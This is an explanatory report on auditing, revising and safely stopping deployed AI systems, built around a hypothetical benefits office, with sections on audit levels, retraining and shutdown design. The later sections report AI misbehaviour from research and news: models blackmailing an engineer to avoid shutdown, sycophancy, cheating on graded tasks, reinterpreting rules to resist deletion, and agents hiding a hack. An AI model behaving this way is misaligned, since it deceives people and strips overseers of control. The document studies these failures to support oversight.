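Developers have good reasons to worry about giving auditors deep access. Anyone who stole a model's parameters would have a copy of the model, and an auditor who works for several rivals could leak secrets between them. Export controls may also bar foreign auditors from seeing some of the material.

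Most of these worries justify controlling access rather than refusing it. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that lets auditors run any analysis on the model but not copy its parameters. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods that companies already use during mergers, such as isolated "clean rooms" for confidential files. They add that the developer should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then prepare for the next ones. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have taken part in trials of one technical system for protecting both sides, but only on small models outside normal use.

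The cost of an audit is hard to avoid. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit of a leading developer deserves. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks or a few months, with queries to several versions and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Practice that differs from the documents, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
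| 2 | Months, with some access to internals, records of decisions and staff interviews | Careless safety work and selective reporting of good results | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years, with full access to models, training data and staff | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the auditors' own monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
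| 4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits.

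Several of the many people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business from it. The levels are still useful, because an auditor who adopts them must state what the audit could not have found.

At the lowest estimate, a level 1 audit of the supplier would cost about $1.20 for each of the benefits office's 250,000 cases a year. The supplier should pay for one audit and share the results with all its customers. The office can then spend its own money auditing its instructions, tools and caseworkers, which no audit of the supplier would cover.

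### New York's hiring audits

The best evidence about compulsory AI audits comes from New York City. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that screen candidates with automated tools to have an independent auditor examine each tool every year and to publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

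For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits by 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) similarly reports 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

Nobody can say how many of the other 373 employers broke the law, because employers judge for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily, for example by giving its score more weight than any other criterion. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which a missing audit is not evidence of a violation. Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit, since the fines come to at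 most $547,500 a year and an audit that reveals discrimination could lead to a more expensive lawsuit.

The published audits have problems of their own. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all those they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. To see how much this could matter, they calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group might have had if all the missing applicants belonged to it:

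selected ÷ (applied + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (applied + missing)

Suppose another 50 applicants in the earlier example did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40 ÷ 150 and their impact ratio would be 0.53. If the tool selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.2. By this method, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues examined could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

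Some auditors tested tools on randomly generated scores rather than real applicants. The law also lets employers rely on data pooled from other companies, so an employer's report may include few or none of its own applicants. One auditor passed tools even when the sex or race of most applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

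The regulator's inspections did not make up for this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's review of the city's enforcement. The city agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same 32. When the state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

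These findings show that researchers with no special access can identify serious faults in an audit if they can locate it, although the findings leave open whether the law has reduced discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits, and some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. The researchers recommend a central public collection that keeps every version. Requiring the same for benefits systems would also be inexpensive.

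### How much developers disclose

An office that can't afford to audit its supplier may have to rely on what the supplier publishes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall does not compare like with like, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators, made several of them stricter and added new companies. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing and how people use their models, all of which an auditor would need to ask about.

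Safety is different from openness, and the Future of Life Institute grades it in a separate index. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company scored above a C+ in the latest edition. The evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. A benefits office shouldn't assume that a supplier's safety policy has stayed the same since the office signed the contract.

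### Which findings survive a change

An audit finding applies to a particular version of a system, used in a particular way at a particular time. If the office found in March that 2% of the drafts it checked were wrong, that remains true of those drafts, but the assistant's error rate may change when somebody edits its instructions. To decide whether a finding still holds, the office can identify what the finding depended on and check whether any of that has changed.

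| Finding in March | New model | New instructions | New tool | Different applicants | Different caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2% of the assistant's drafts are wrong | Check again | Check again | Check again | Check again | Holds |
| The case-file software blocks any refusal that no caseworker has approved | Holds | Holds | Check again | Holds | Holds |
| Caseworkers read the attachments before approving a refusal | Check again | Check again | Check again | Probably holds | Check again |
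| Nobody altered the log entries for February | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The second finding still holds with a new model because the block is in separate software, but a new tool might be able to write to the case file without going through it. A better model could invalidate the third finding by making caseworkers less careful, as they get used to drafts that need no correction. The last finding is about the past, so no later change affects it, though a new tool might fail to write to the log.

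After a change of model, someone auditing the office can therefore keep the second and fourth findings and recheck only the other two.

New York's law instead treats an audit as valid for one year. An employer could replace most of a tool the day after its audit and keep using the old result for the rest of the year. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether this had happened, because the reports often didn't identify the tool's version. An annual audit would suit the benefits assistant just as badly, because if staff edit its instructions once a month, the finding about drafts describes the current assistant for about one month of the year.

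Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse or lose status when one of them changes significantly. They admit that nobody has agreed how large that change must be. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions shouldn't cancel an audit, but changing "yearly income" to "current income" probably should. If the supplier updates the model without notice, the office is most likely to learn from its canary cases that the finding has lapsed.

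### Periodic, event-triggered and continuous audits

A yearly audit suits things that change slowly and that auditors have to learn by talking to people, such as whether caseworkers feel able to overrule the assistant. It misses problems that arise and are fixed between visits, and managers who know the date can prepare for it.

An event-triggered audit follows a change or incident, such as a new model or a wrongly stopped payment. It focuses effort on findings that have just gone out of date, but it depends on someone recognising and reporting the event. A gradual change, such as a rise in the number of applicants living on irregular income, has no single event to trigger an audit.

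Continuous auditing can detect such a gradual change, because software or staff check a sample of decisions all the time. But it covers only what they can measure routinely, and the office's own staff will probably run it, which brings back the problem of independence. An outside auditor could reduce this problem by choosing the sample herself and rechecking some of the results.

Brundage and colleagues recommend using all three, matching each to how fast the thing it checks changes. The office could arrange outside interviews once a year, retest the drafts after every significant change and keep checking its weekly sample of 100 decisions.

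### Audits that measure their own uncertainty

A weekly sample gives an estimate, so the auditor should report its uncertainty. Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating an audit as a continuing estimate of the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit. Their position paper does not test the idea on a working system, but the benefits office could apply it with simple statistics.

Suppose at most 5% of the office's decisions may be wrong, and the auditor finds two errors in this week's sample of 100. She can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 6.2%, so she can't yet say that the office is within the limit. If she finds eight errors in 400 decisions over four weeks, that upper bound falls to about 3.6%, which is low enough to say that the office is within the limit.

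She can combine the four weeks only if they describe the same system. If the supplier replaced the model after the third week, only the last 100 cases come from the current one, and the figure goes back to 6.2%. At these sample sizes and error rates, an office that changed its assistant every week would never have enough evidence to show that it was within the limit.

Repeated checks also produce false alarms. The office's rule for its weekly sample produces one only about once every 65 weeks, but the chance of at least one in a year of 50 samples is about 54%. Vadlamani and colleagues point to statistical methods for repeated decisions that can limit this risk, though they usually detect real problems more slowly.

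People may also disagree about what an audit should measure. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score means the same thing for each group.

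The same dispute could arise over benefits. Suppose 800 of 1,000 disabled applicants qualify, compared with 500 of 1,000 others. In both groups, the assistant wrongly refuses 10% of those who qualify and correctly refuses 90% of those who don't. An auditor who measures how many qualifying applicants were refused will find the same 10% rate in both groups. An auditor who measures how many refusals were wrong will find 31% for disabled applicants (80 of 260) and 10% for the others (50 of 500). Both calculations are correct, so the office should agree on the measure with claimants' groups before the audit begins, and publish both figures if they can't agree.

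## How can a deployed AI system be changed or stopped safely?

An audit may show that the benefits assistant wrongly refuses people whose income varies from month to month. The office then has to correct the assistant while 1,000 applications a day keep arriving. The office could stop giving those cases to the assistant, rewrite its instructions, add a check on its drafts, replace the model or ask the supplier to retrain it. The slower changes affect more of the system and put more of the earlier test results out of date. The times in the table are rough guesses for an office of this size.

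| Means of change | What it can alter | Likely time | What the office has to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings and permissions | Which tools the assistant may use and which cases it receives | Minutes | Whether the block works, and whether staff can handle the extra cases |
| Written policy | How the assistant treats a kind of case | Hours or days | Past cases of that kind, and a sample of all the others |
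| Separate safeguards | Which drafts can take effect | Days or weeks | How many bad drafts get through, and how many good ones the safeguard blocks |
| Replacement model | Everything the model does | Weeks, or days for a tested standby | Every finding about the drafts, and how caseworkers respond to them |
| Retraining | The model's habits | Weeks or months | The same, plus situations unlike the training examples |

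An office will often need two of these, a quick one to limit the harm today and a slower one to remove the fault.

### Changes that leave the model alone

If the form has a box that identifies people with irregular income, technicians can start sending them all to a caseworker within minutes, as long as staff have time for the extra cases. This change doesn't affect findings about the assistant's other drafts. Permissions are also easy to test. A technician removes the assistant's permission to record refusals, tells it to record one, and checks whether the case-file system rejects the attempt.

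Written policy is the text the assistant reads each time it handles a case. If the office keeps this text in its own file, outside any supplier's product, staff can rewrite the rule on irregular income in an afternoon and use the same file with a new model later. Exact figures belong in ordinary software, because comparing an income of 21,600 with a limit of 24,000 doesn't require a language model.

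Adding a rule can also change how a model applies the existing ones. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, studied models that judge whether another model's answer breaks a rule. One answer encouraged a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked this answer against a rule on regulated advice alone, but found none when it checked the answer against OpenAI's whole Model Spec, which contains that rule. When judges were inconsistent, they were nearly always more lenient with the larger set of rules, and inconsistencies became more common as the set grew. Clearer rules and further training helped, but prompting the judges to reason in a structured way did not reliably help.

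These results don't establish which judgement is right, since a rule read on its own may seem stricter than its author intended. They also come from judging answers rather than drafting decisions, though a similar effect seems likely there. An office that adds a line to its policy after every complaint may end up with a long policy that the assistant applies more loosely than the short one. After each edit, staff should rerun some old cases that the edit wasn't meant to affect.

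A separate safeguard is software that checks each draft before it takes effect. Suppose 20 of a day's 1,000 drafts are wrong, and the checker catches 90% of them but also flags 3% of the good drafts. Staff then review 47 drafts to stop 18 errors, and the other two get through. Anthropic accepted a similar trade-off with the filter it added to Fable 5. A fixed rule, such as blocking any refusal that no caseworker has approved, avoids these false alarms but works only for conditions that software can check exactly.

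### Putting a new model behind the same interface

A stable interface is a fixed format for what the office's software sends to a model and what the model returns. For the assistant, the software might send the application, the policy and a list of tools, and get back four fields: the decision, the income used, the rule applied and the reason. A small adapter translates between this format and each supplier's own, so technicians can change the model without rewriting the case-file software.

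The interface can require income to be a yearly figure, and software can reject a reply with text in that field. But the interface can't specify how much evidence of income is enough, or when a gap in someone's payslips calls for a question instead of a refusal. Two models can return correctly formatted replies to the same application and reach opposite decisions, so a model that fits the interface still needs further testing.

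Suppose the office tests a new model on 1,000 old cases whose correct decisions it knows. It deliberately included many difficult ones, so the old model gets 8% of the test cases wrong, compared with 2% in ordinary work. The new model gets 6% of the same cases wrong.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 890 | 30 | 920 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 30 | 80 |
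| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 92% to 94%. The new model corrects 50 wrong decisions but gets 30 others wrong that the old model got right. Engineers call these new errors regressions. They make up half of the new model's errors, and they may do more damage than the errors the old model also made. Caseworkers have learned where the old model tends to go wrong and read those drafts carefully, but the new errors may occur in cases they have stopped worrying about.

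Regressions occur because training changes many parameters together, so a change that improves one kind of answer can make another worse. The office's instructions may also contribute. If staff told the assistant to be stricter about missing payslips because the old model was too lenient, a new model without that fault may follow the same instruction and refuse people who should be paid.

Some of the 30 may not be regressions, since a model can write different drafts for the same application on different days. The office can measure this by running the old model twice. If 10 cases go from right to wrong between those two runs, around 10 of the 30 could be ordinary variation.

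The improvement could also be luck. If the new model were no better than the old one, each of the 80 cases that changed would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would happen about 3% of the time. The new model is therefore probably better, by between 0.2 and 3.8 percentage points.

The overall figure also doesn't show which applicants the new errors affect. Suppose relatives submitted 50 of the 1,000 applications on the applicants' behalf. The old model got 45 of these right, and the new one gets 25 right. On the other 950, accuracy rises from 92% to 96%. Rejecting the new model would keep about 40 avoidable errors among those 950, while adopting it for everyone would give half of the people who apply through a relative a wrong draft. The best choice may be to adopt the new model but send applications from relatives to caseworkers until someone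 finds the cause. If these are 5% of daily applications, caseworkers would receive 50 of them a day.

### Trial runs, staged release and rollback

Developers use fixed tests in much the same way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company turns known failures into sets of test tasks and tracks results across generations of models to find regressions. However, a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often, not less, in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even where they did not accurately predict how often a model would misbehave.

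A trial run on live applications reduces this problem. For two weeks, the office could send a copy of every application to the new model while the old one keeps drafting the real decisions. The new model may look things up, but software discards anything it tries to write. If the models disagree on 3% of cases, a caseworker has 30 disagreements a day to settle, a tenth of the number staff can decide. The office has to pay for two models, and the comparison won't reveal errors that both models make. The office also can't see what would happen after the new model asked an applicant for a payslip, because the applicant never receives the request.

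In a staged release, the new model first handles a small share of applicants' real cases, and the office increases the share in steps. At 5%, the model handles 50 cases a day, or 500 in two weeks. If it makes a serious mistake in one case in 100 and staff review every draft, they are almost certain to find at least one among the 500. If the mistake affects one case in 1,000, the chance of finding one is 39%. Software should choose the cases at random and keep each case with the same model until it closes.

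Rollback means returning to the previous version. An office that rolls back a model also has to restore the instructions and tools that were used with it, or it will be running a combination that nobody has tested. Rollback also requires the old model to still be available. An office with six months' notice of a model's retirement could finish switching by the end of the fourth month, which would leave two months when it could still switch back.

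Rolling back doesn't correct decisions that the new model has already made. If it handled 100 cases a day for six days before anyone noticed a fault, staff have 600 cases to review, which takes two days. If the office had switched everyone to the new model at once, staff would have 6,000 cases to review, which would take 20 days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

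OpenAI had combined several changes to how it trained the model, including a reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI checked the model in four ways before release: fixed tests, hands-on use by experts, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. The fixed tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

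A longer trial would probably not have helped much, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like being agreed with. The benefits office could make the same mistake by asking caseworkers to rate the new model's drafts, because caseworkers may prefer drafts that need no editing and match their first impression of the applicant, even when those drafts are wrong.

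OpenAI then responded in stages, starting with the fastest fix. It watched how people used the model over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT's model reads before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. It worked on the training process afterwards.

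OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, consider an extra trial phase for volunteers, and hold back future releases that have behaviour problems, even when the figures look good. The last measure is the most useful for an office with few specialists, because an experienced caseworker who thinks the new drafts read oddly may have noticed something that no test covers.

### What retraining can fix

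Retraining changes the model's parameters by giving it more examples or rewards. An office that rents its model usually has to ask the supplier to retrain it, and the model's behavior may change in fewer situations than either expects.

When Anthropic put older Claude models in fictional situations where they could achieve a goal by unethical means, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training meant to reduce such behaviour. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

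Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a very different set of examples, with one twenty-eighth as much text, in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The model trained on them also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on situations close to the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. They consider that kind of training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories of AIs behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

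The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its principles more closely, the rate of misbehaviour on the test was 19% instead of about 1%. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and the researchers can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) observes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading a retrained model's written reasoning may therefore reveal less about whether the training worked.

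Other experiments show how hard it is to predict what a model will learn from its examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents explaining their intended values before giving them examples of behaviour. In one test, described in The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, two models learned the same preferences about cheese. The model whose documents explained these preferences as pro-American later favoured pro-American policies, while the model whose documents explained them in terms of affordability later preferred accessible art and fashion. The same method reduced misbehaviour in shutdown scenarios from 54% to 7% in one open model, but the researchers had not tested whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

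Unwanted habits can also be narrow or broad. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two cases. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on graded tasks whose poor design encouraged cheating. It cheated on other graded tasks but behaved normally elsewhere, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

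There is also evidence that retraining can work well on a fault that people already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten such faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods carried over to a test the agents had not trained for, to long simulated conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten faults had public benchmarks, which will not exist for a fault in a benefits office's system.

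These results support training on examples that explain the reason for a decision, and testing on cases unlike those examples. If the supplier trains the assistant on 500 corrected decisions about people with several small jobs, the office should also test it on a carer with irregular grants and a musician paid by the concert. If those decisions are still wrong, the assistant has learned about small jobs but not about irregular income in general.

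### Changes approved in advance

Where a regulator has to approve an AI system, each change raises the question of whether the system needs approval again. Makers may leave known faults in place if every change requires new approval, because corrections take too long. But if no change requires it, the approved system may gradually become one that nobody has assessed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices have some changes reviewed in advance. Its final guidance for devices with AI software is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Under the December 2024 version, a plan describes the changes the maker intends to make and how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker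 can carry out the changes it covers without a new application for each one. Some modifications still require an application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

For example, a company that sells software for finding strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it whenever hospitals buy a new type of scanner. Its plan could require the new version to find at least 95% of the strokes in 2,000 scans from that scanner, and to do no worse than before on scans from older scanners. If a version finds only 93%, the company can't release it under the plan. The plan also wouldn't cover using the software to look for tumours.

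Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before release. It needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act expressly excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. An organisation that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

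Extending the assistant from housing support to disability benefits would change its purpose, so the office would probably need a new assessment. It is less clear whether replacing the model would require one, because the Act doesn't say how much a system's behaviour may change before compliance is affected. If the office had described the replacement in its original assessment, along with the 1,000 old cases, the trial run and the results it would accept, it would have a good argument that it had planned the change.

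Approving changes in advance works only if someone has thought of the right tests. A plan based on OpenAI's early 2025 tests would probably have allowed the sycophantic update, which did well on them. A change plan should therefore name someone who can block a version that has passed every test but cannot release one that has failed.

### Is a resilient system harder to stop?

Retries, standby models and software that resumes after a crash help the assistant survive a failure, but they could also restart an assistant that somebody meant to stop. Suppose a manager blocks access to the model because the assistant is refusing people who qualify. The office's software treats this as an outage and switches to the second supplier's model, which receives the same faulty instructions, and the refusals resume within a minute.

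The service can continue without any AI running, so the office should have two separate commands. One withdraws a model and starts the fallback. The other stops the assistant, whichever model it is using, and blocks every automatic restart until a person cancels the command.

The assistant is easier to stop if the service is resilient enough to run without it. With a full staff, the office can meet its deadline even if the assistant is off for seven days, so the manager can stop it as soon as she suspects a problem and investigate afterwards. If the office has let its caseworkers go, she has to weigh her suspicion against leaving 1,000 people a day without a decision, and she will probably wait for more evidence.

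How the assistant stops also matters, because an abrupt halt could leave cases half-finished. Over an eight-hour day, it starts about two cases a minute. If each takes four minutes, an abrupt halt would interrupt about eight. One applicant's file might show a payment even though her letter hasn't been sent. Staff would have to reconcile these cases with the ledger, but there would be few of them. An abrupt halt is far more dangerous for a car in fast traffic or a hospital pump.

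The assistant would reach a safe stopping state by taking no new cases, finishing or cancelling its current step, saving its progress and handing its open cases to staff. This takes longer than an abrupt halt and relies on the assistant to follow the procedure correctly, which it may not do if the manager is stopping it because an attacker has taken control. Separate software could first remove the assistant's permission to change anything, then give it two minutes to save its progress, and then shut it down whether or not it has finished.

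### Systems that might resist

AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. They worry that many systems would not be corrigible, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can do little to achieve that goal afterward. This holds even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. The blackmail in Anthropic's tests looks like an example, although Kutasov and colleagues attribute it mainly to gaps in safety training, where the model fell back on patterns it had learned from fiction about AIs.

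One answer is to make the AI uncertain whether its plan is good. Suppose an AI estimates a 60% chance that an action will do good worth 10 and a 40% chance that it will do harm worth 10. Acting without supervision is worth 2 on average (6 − 4). If a person can recognise the harmful case and stop the AI, the harm never happens and the average rises to 6. The AI therefore achieves more by its own standard if it leaves the off switch alone. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this argument in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

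The argument depends on the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability q, the average becomes 6 − 10q, which is more than 2 only when q is below 40%. An AI that thought people chose wrongly more often than that, or that was certain of its plan, would have no reason to accept the switch.

Rules alone may not be enough to make a model safe to change or stop. Li, Wichers and colleagues found that models trained only on rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm, The Decoder reports. For example, a model might describe its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent. Models that had also learned the reasons for the rules generalised better.

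In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code is meant to guide their development from 2027. It requires that a model never resist correction or shutdown and that it treat any breach of the code as a failure (The Indian Express, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*). A model that completes a task by breaking the rules has therefore failed at it. Microsoft intends to train its models on the code after a public comment period, so the code's effect will depend on how widely that training generalises.

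In a 10 October post quoted in NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start. He wrote that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut it down in the middle of a task. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* explains that the controls should sit outside the model, where it cannot change them, and should not depend on the model to recognise its own mistake. For instance, a model might recommend a payment without having the authority to make it.

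Nadella's brake protects an office that rents its model better than training does, because the office controls its own permissions but can't inspect the supplier's training. The brake also works if the code of conduct fails. Training is still useful because the brake helps only after somebody has noticed a problem, and the assistant keeps starting two cases a minute until then.

The shutdown control has to stop everything the assistant has started. The Indian Express reports that about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and that they sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Stopping one of those agents would have achieved very little. If the benefits assistant can start helper agents, they should all use permissions that the office can cancel together, and a technician should test the cancellation during the annual outage exercise.

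Someone with the authority to stop the assistant also has to be available. If only the head of the service may stop it, nobody can do so while she is on a flight. The office could let any senior caseworker stop it alone but require two people to restart it, including one who has read the log. If someone stopped it by mistake, the office would lose a few hours of drafts, some of which caseworkers could write by hand.

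## How can institutions keep their decisions about AI open to revision?

A senior caseworker can stop the benefits assistant for an afternoon, but managers, regulators and legislators decide whether the office should use it at all. They have little evidence when they first decide and will have much more after a year. How they make the first decision largely determines whether they can act on that later evidence.

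### The parts of a revisable decision

Suppose the office wants to extend the assistant from housing support to disability benefits. A promise to keep the extension under review wouldn't oblige anybody to do anything. A decision that people can revise in practice needs a limited first commitment, something to measure, a trigger, a person with the authority to act, and a date by which somebody must decide again. The table compares an invented plan for the office with a real pilot in Utah.

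| Part | Benefits office | Utah's acne pilot |
|---|---|---|
| First commitment | 50 disability claims a day for six months | Eight creams and gels, for adults with mild or moderate acne |
| Measure | Wrong drafts among 100 that caseworkers recheck each week | Side effects, and how often physicians agree with the software |
| Trigger | Six wrong drafts in a week return all the claims to caseworkers | The 100th and 500th patients |
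| Authority | The head of the benefits service | The state's AI office and the agency that regulates the profession |
| Review date | The end of the sixth month | The end of the first year |

The review date matters even if nothing goes wrong. Without it, an extension that never sets off its trigger could continue for years after a cheaper or better arrangement becomes available, because nobody would have a reason to reconsider it.

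### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, the New York company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah that lets its software issue first prescriptions for acne. Patients scan their faces with an app and give their medical history, and the software scores the acne and picks a treatment. Utah waived its law requiring a licensed prescriber, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The pilot excludes severe acne, oral drugs and patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

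The state's AI office cannot grant such an exception unless the head of the agency that regulates the profession also signs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Utah Department of Commerce describes these agreements as temporary tests, not endorsements of the technology.

In Utah's AI acne prescription program, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, the software sends prescriptions without prior approval and physicians review them afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. HealthDay reports a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions, while KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports a weekly sample. With a monthly check, a new fault could affect patients for up to a month before a physician reviewed any of the prescriptions.

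Published accounts describe the stages by numbers of patients and mention no error rate that would stop the pilot from moving on. A pilot can reach a set number of patients even if many of its prescriptions are wrong. HealthDay reports that two other companies with Utah-approved pilots need regulators' written permission before they reduce human oversight. Requiring permission is a better rule, provided the regulators know what evidence to look for.

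Nolla has to report how often its software agrees with physicians. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that they agreed in more than 96% of cases in the company's internal tests. If that holds in real use, physicians should disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions. Regulators could pause the pilot if disagreements among those 100 reach nine. This rule would pause the pilot about 2% of the time if the true disagreement rate were 4%, and 68% of the time if it were 10%.

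Some disagreements matter more than others. Two physicians might reasonably choose different gels for the same patient, but a single prescription that ignored a pregnancy should be enough to stop the pilot. If the software makes a mistake that serious for one patient in 200, physicians have a 39% chance of seeing at least one among the first 100 patients and a 92% chance among the first 500.

The final stage is much weaker if the pilot stays small. With 200 new patients a month, a 10% sample contains 20 prescriptions, so physicians would take ten months on average to find the first such mistake, and the pilot lasts only twelve. If they checked at least 100 prescriptions a month, the average would fall to two months or less.

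Patient numbers also don't show whether enough time has passed to judge the results. Acne treatments often take weeks to work, so if 100 people signed up in the first week, the pilot could move to its next stage before anyone knew how they had fared. Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, so the company could follow the first 100 for eight weeks before physicians stopped approving prescriptions in advance.

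Oversight should tighten automatically but loosen only when someone signs off. A serious side effect or a new version of the software would then return the pilot to its first stage until regulators decided otherwise. An unnecessary return would take up some physicians' time, but a late one could hurt patients. Caution also has a drawback, because software that needs a physician's approval for every prescription is limited in how much it can shorten the wait for a dermatologist, which Nolla says averages 61 days in Utah.

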